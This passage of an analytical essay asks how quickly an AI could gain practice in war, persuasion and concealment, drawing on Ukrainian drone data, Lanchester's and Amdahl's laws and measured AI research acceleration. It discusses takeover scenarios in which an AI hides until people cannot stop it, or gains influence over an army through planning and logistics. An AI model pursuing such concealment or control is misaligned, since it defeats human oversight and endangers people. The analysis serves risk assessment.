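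The 5 million frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, so they show a great variety of situations, even though they would make less than two days of video at 30 frames a second. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI* says the footage includes soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving to avoid a drone. An AI can therefore learn something about how people react to an attack, which would be hard to simulate from scratch.

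In August, Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's combat data. Up to 12 British companies may train AI on the data, which stays inside Ukraine's protected system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). In May, Tom Reed guessed that no AI company had data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Ukraine's combat statistics might help answer that question, so AI companies may lack the data partly because Ukraine owns it. Reed expects such records to make the countries that have them more powerful.

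The labelled frames teach an AI to recognize and follow targets. They don't record why a commander attacked one village and not another, or what would have happened after a different decision. They also go out of date. Drone designs in Ukraine change every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three-year drone technology pact*, so an AI trained on three-month-old footage could be two designs behind.

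### AI on the planning staff

Armies are starting to use AI for planning as well, but there is little public evidence of how well it plans. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) says that companies and governments are building, testing or selling language-model agents that combine battlefield information and help manage operations. Britain is considering using the Ukrainian data for "decision support" as well as for identifying targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

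Researchers have trouble testing AI-written plans. *WARBENCH* (2026) reports that they mostly score plans by tactical success, and warns that rewarding an AI for enemy casualties or captured territory could repeat the mistakes of past wars of attrition. *IFPV* (2026) instead tests plans in a detailed simulation, but acknowledges that traditional military simulators, which follow rules written by people, are often limited when an intelligent opponent tries something new.

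The former US counterintelligence chief Joel Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve military planning and short-term political forecasts. But he doesn't think it will end strategic surprise, partly because opponents will use AI to create false information.

### Generals without experience

Human commanders also lack experience of the war they are about to fight. Dwight Eisenhower had never been in combat when he took charge of the Allied invasion of North Africa in 1942. Clausewitz called peacetime exercises a "weak substitute" for war but still thought them immensely important, because a soldier who has met a difficulty even once is already "half acquainted" with it. He also advised countries long at peace to recruit foreign officers with recent experience. An AI could study the records and memoirs of thousands of such officers.

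Skeptics can answer that Eisenhower had been an army officer for 27 years, had helped to run large exercises, and commanded British officers who were experienced. His troops still had to learn by fighting. The Germans beat them badly at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in February 1943, and the Americans improved over the following months. The United States could recover from losing that battle, but an AI that lost its first one might be shut down. However, Kasserine is also evidence against the strong practice objection, because the Americans needed months of practice, not decades.

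Defenders can also argue that weapons and supplies often matter more than brilliant strategy. A simple model of battle that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 shows why. If everyone on each side can fire at everyone on the other, a side's fighting strength is

effectiveness of each weapon × (number of weapons)².

Suppose one side has 1,000 drones and the other has 2,000, but each drone on the smaller side is three times as effective. If a side's strength is the effectiveness of each drone times the square of the number of drones, the smaller side has a strength of 3 million and the larger side 4 million. The larger side wins with 1,000 drones left. So an AI that was very good at running factories might win without being an outstanding general. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves think machines will have the advantage in logistics.

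Skeptics answer that an AI has to get the factories first, while its opponents already have factories and armies. Lanchester's model also assumes that the enemy stands and fights. In Vietnam, the United States had far more firepower than its opponents, but they avoided many of the battles it wanted and outlasted its willingness to continue.

An AI seeking power might avoid open war. In Bostrom's scenario, it acts openly only once people can do little to stop it. An AI could also work for an existing army. If a government relied on it for intelligence, supplies and planning, the AI would gain influence over the government's forces and learn from real operations.

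Skeptics reply that this plan replaces skill at war with skill at persuasion and sustained concealment, which may also take practice. Soldiers would have to follow the AI's orders, and some might refuse or report them. This reply will weaken if armies replace many soldiers with autonomous weapons, because whoever controls the software could then command the weapons without persuading anyone.

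## How quickly could an AI get the practice it lacks?

Skeptics argue that war, negotiation and sustained concealment all take practice, and they tend to assume that an AI would need years to learn them, as people do. Defenders reply that even if the practice is necessary, a machine could get through it far sooner. However, an AI that worked for an army could learn from real operations only as fast as they took place.

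### Speed, copies and shared lessons

An apprentice thinks at a human pace, does one job at a time and can teach others only part of what they learn. On good enough hardware, a model can run much faster than a person thinks, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. The copies use the same adjustable numbers, so a training program can combine the results of all their attempts into one update to those numbers. Every later copy then starts with what the earlier ones learned.

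In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought write that an AI might spend the equivalent of a million years studying an area of mathematics that is only five years old. They add that it could become expert in many sciences and apply ideas from one to another.

AI companies already run many copies at once. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the developer may learn little more from a thousand failed attempts than from one.

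### Three hours of shopping

Copies and speed can't shorten what researchers call serial time, the time taken by steps that must follow one another. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this limit on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* with the example of a shopping trip. Someone spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. The trip now takes an hour and 12 minutes instead of three hours, which is only 2.5 times faster.

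Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

| Share of the work that gets faster | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if it is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Two thirds | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.9 |
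| 99 percent | 9.2 | 91 |

How quickly an AI could get practice depends far more on how long it has to wait for other things to happen than on how fast it thinks. Someone who practises hacking on a private copy of a program spends little time waiting for anything except the computer, but a diplomat spends most of a negotiation waiting for other people to reply, consult their governments and change their minds.

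Yudkowsky and Soares think the shopping trip makes the limit look stricter than it is, because a clever shopper would also find a quicker way to shop. They list ways to replace tests with thought, and they also cite the Human Genome Project, whose planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that people can remove a bottleneck once they work on it. But the project still took 13 years, most of which passed before the better methods were in full use. A faster thinker might have invented those methods sooner, but somebody would still have had to build and test the machines.

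### Fifty rounds of practice

Suppose a skill takes 10,000 attempts to learn, and each attempt lasts a week. One agent would need 192 years. A thousand copies working at the same time would need ten weeks. But if the attempts must be split into 50 rounds, each building on the lessons of the last, the practice would take at least 50 weeks. Each round would then contain 200 attempts, leaving 800 of the thousand copies idle, and a million copies would be no faster than a thousand.

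With enough copies, the time needed is the number of rounds multiplied by how long each attempt takes to produce a result.

| Time until an attempt produces a result | Example | Time for 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | An attack on a private copy of a program | 2 days |
| A day | An email that needs a reply | 7 weeks |
| A week | A short sales campaign | 50 weeks |
| Three months | A business deal | 12.5 years |
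| Four years | A US presidential election | 200 years |

Extra copies can also reduce the number of rounds, up to a point. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI studied how neural networks learn images, text and games. They found that the number of adjustments S and the total number of examples E roughly follow the rule

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1,

where S_min is the smallest number of adjustments that could ever be enough and E_min is the smallest number of examples. A learner that uses twice the minimum number of examples needs twice the minimum number of adjustments. To get within 10 percent of the minimum number of adjustments, it needs 11 times the minimum number of examples. Nothing gets it below S_min.

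For present methods, that minimum can be very high. AlphaZero adjusted its network about 300,000 times in the four hours it took to overtake Stockfish. If each adjustment had required a week of real events, the same training would have taken almost 6,000 years. So an AI could not learn diplomacy the way AlphaZero learned chess. It would have to start with most of the necessary knowledge and learn a lot from each round. This must be possible to some extent, since human diplomats become competent after far fewer than 300,000 negotiations.

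Practising on real people, unlike practising in a simulator, also risks alerting them. If 200 officials receive similar strange proposals in the same week, some of them may compare notes.

### A year in a data centre or a decade in the world

The fastest forecasts rely on AI that improves AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, AI systems take over programming at a leading company in early 2027. They speed up research on their successors, which speed up the research further, and by the end of the year the company has a superintelligence. The models never really finish training, because the company updates them every day with data that the previous day's version produced. Reed quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra describing an extreme view that is even faster, in which technologies that would take people centuries arrive within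 months, weeks or days.

On this view, AI researchers don't need to practise every skill. They only need to invent a much better way of learning, which their successors can apply to anything. Reed's objection, that a laboratory needs real problems to find out whether a learning method is any good, applies to inventing that method. But the new method doesn't have to be perfect to save time. In the 50-round example, a method that needed ten rounds instead of 50 would cut the practice from 50 weeks to ten.

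Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position in the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks they would not transform the world in days, because experiments take time, some data don't exist, people and laws would slow them down, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. But he expects them to find ways around many of these limits over time, and to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

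By the shopping formula, if nearly instant thought made biology ten times faster, about a tenth of the time biology now takes would be unavoidable waiting. Amodei defends such a small share by arguing that many discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years or so to see its use. During that time, they mostly lacked the idea. Critics who expect faster progress answer that nobody knows how much a superintelligence could find in existing data, so Amodei has no good reason to put the limit at tenfold. However, Amodei's essay describes AI that scientists and governments want to help. An AI working in secret would have less access to laboratories and patients.

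In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stresses that current AI models don't learn on the job. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away after a mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has also never played. However good the instructions get, nobody learns to play well. Patel thinks this is why companies can't yet use models as they use human employees, who become valuable by learning a workplace's habits and correcting their own small errors.

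Patel is skeptical only about the near future. Once AI can learn on the job, copies of one model could work throughout the economy and pool what they learn, so the model would in effect learn every job at once. Reed quotes Patel's name for this, a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". It would give an AI the varied practice that Reed thinks it needs, perhaps quickly, but in ordinary workplaces where people could see it happening. Reed adds that AI companies may take over whole industries, one at a time, to get the data rather than wait for customers to provide the practice.

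MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together these trends allow total AI research effort to grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 percent for human researchers. They calculate that producing a century's worth of technology in ten years would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. Even on their conservative assumptions, it would rise ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matched human researchers.

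They accept that experiments would slow things down, and allow for this by assuming that researchers would need ten times more thinking. This overestimates what extra thinking can do. If more than a tenth of the time needed for progress in a field is waiting that can't be shortened, the field can't advance ten times faster, however much thinking is available. Their better answer is that technology as a whole could advance by a century even if particle physics stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and other fields with little waiting advanced far enough. That is a reasonable way to measure progress, but it doesn't help an AI whose plan depends on one slow skill, such as running a conspiracy, because new mathematics wouldn't replace the practice it needs.

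Slow practice might not give people the time to react that some skeptics hope for. According to the same analysis, if technology advanced ten times faster while people stayed the same, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Three years of AI practice might then leave people little useful time to respond.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

The first stage of the *AI 2027* scenario is now partly measurable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. But Infobae reports that some of the improvement may have come from researchers delegating different tasks. An earlier edition, from September, shows that over half of the successful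 four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

People also still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with an AI agent. One idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change.

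Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's working code, but people still had to edit about 88 percent of changes, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). But Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities. Both statements could be true, because the company had released three more models by then, but an interview with a company's chief is weaker evidence than the company's own tests.

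The largest measured speed-up is at Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data for 11 weeks. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from using AI in the research. METR also ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

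| Company | Measure of progress | Recent pace compared with the earlier or general trend |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many tests | 16.4 points a year instead of 14, or 1.2 times |
| Google DeepMind | Its own index of 92 tests | 0.118 points a month instead of 0.091, or 1.3 times (not statistically significant) |
| Anthropic | Its version of Epoch AI's index | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

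The OpenAI figures, from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), compare OpenAI's progress since August 2025 with Epoch AI's estimate for the best models since late 2024. The three measures therefore aren't strictly comparable, but none is evidence of the 10- or 100-fold acceleration that the fastest forecasts require. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a twofold speed-up is still several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident.

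Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement. METR also gave little weight to informal votes in which Anthropic employees estimated that AI let them work up to 12 times faster.

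The shopping formula explains why individual gains can be so much larger than the company's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. If coding took 60 percent of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, total output would rise only 2.1-fold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used more careful economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, although some colleagues disagree. Higher output doesn't translate directly into better models, because researchers also have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

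### Practice on similar tasks or general ability

Faster AI research matters to the practice objection only if it improves skills that the research doesn't exercise. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a useful test of this. It gives AI agents real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, including animation, architecture and game design, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professionals'. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

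This is a remarkable rise in a little over a year, in fields where Reed would expect AI companies to lack records of the work. The agents probably hadn't practised on the test, because the researchers keep most of the projects private. But developers may have trained them on other design and animation tasks, and companies rarely publish what their models have practised. The rise therefore shows that AI can quickly get better at varied work, but not how much of the improvement came from transfer. The projects also have a clear brief and a finished product that somebody can judge, unlike a long negotiation.

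Other evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through problems step by step, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. This practice seems to have caused much of the recent progress, but a habit of checking one's work also helps with many other tasks.

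METR measures tasks by how long they take people, as AISI does for hacking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mostly uses tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete is also growing exponentially in other fields, at similar rates but from very different starting points. It expects this length to vary by several powers of ten across all useful work. The similar growth rates suggest a common cause, such as better general models, but the different levels suggest that practice, or the difficulty of the field, still matters a great deal.

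If those trends continued, AI would reach the same level in each field, but at different times. A field in which AI could handle tasks only a hundredth as long as in software would need between six and seven doublings of task length to reach software's present level. At software's recent rate of 4.2 months per doubling, that would take about 28 months, which is much shorter than a human career but long enough for people to notice. The calculation would fail for any skill whose growth depended on slow feedback from the world.

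The amount of practice doesn't fully explain how well AI models do different tasks inside OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis, 43 percent for building research infrastructure and only 25 percent for code that runs finished models for users. If models were best at what they had practised most, they should do better at programming than at communicating. A likely reason for the low score on code that runs finished models is that it has to work with the company's own large systems, which don't appear in public training text, while a reader may accept a message that is just good enough. A new human employee would also need time to learn those systems, and Patel says AI can't yet do this kind of learning well.

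### Learning on the job

The simplest way for an agent to learn on the job is to keep notes. This can be enough for a short task, as it was for the agents that attacked Hugging Face using a shared message board. But notes don't work well for skills that are hard to put into words. They also help only if the agent rereads them at the right moment, which Luna, the AI shop manager, failed to do.

A developer could instead let the model's adjustable numbers keep changing while it works. In January 2026, Hassabis said that Google was investigating whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). The main technical problem is that teaching a network something new can damage what it learned before. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study notes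 on a passage and then learn from them. It correctly answered 47 percent of questions about a passage it could no longer see, compared with 33.5 percent when it trained on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

Companies can also train the next version of a model on its users' responses. Cursor, which makes programming software, described a fast example in September 2025. Its model suggests code as people type, more than 400 million times a day, and the company records whether they accept each suggestion. Cursor could release a new version and collect enough results to improve it again in about two hours. The improved model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often.

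At that speed, 50 rounds of practice on real people would take about four days. But a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds, while results in other kinds of work can take months. If a company's AI took part in 10,000 business negotiations at once, it could collect 10,000 results in a single round, but if each negotiation lasted three months, it would get only four rounds a year.
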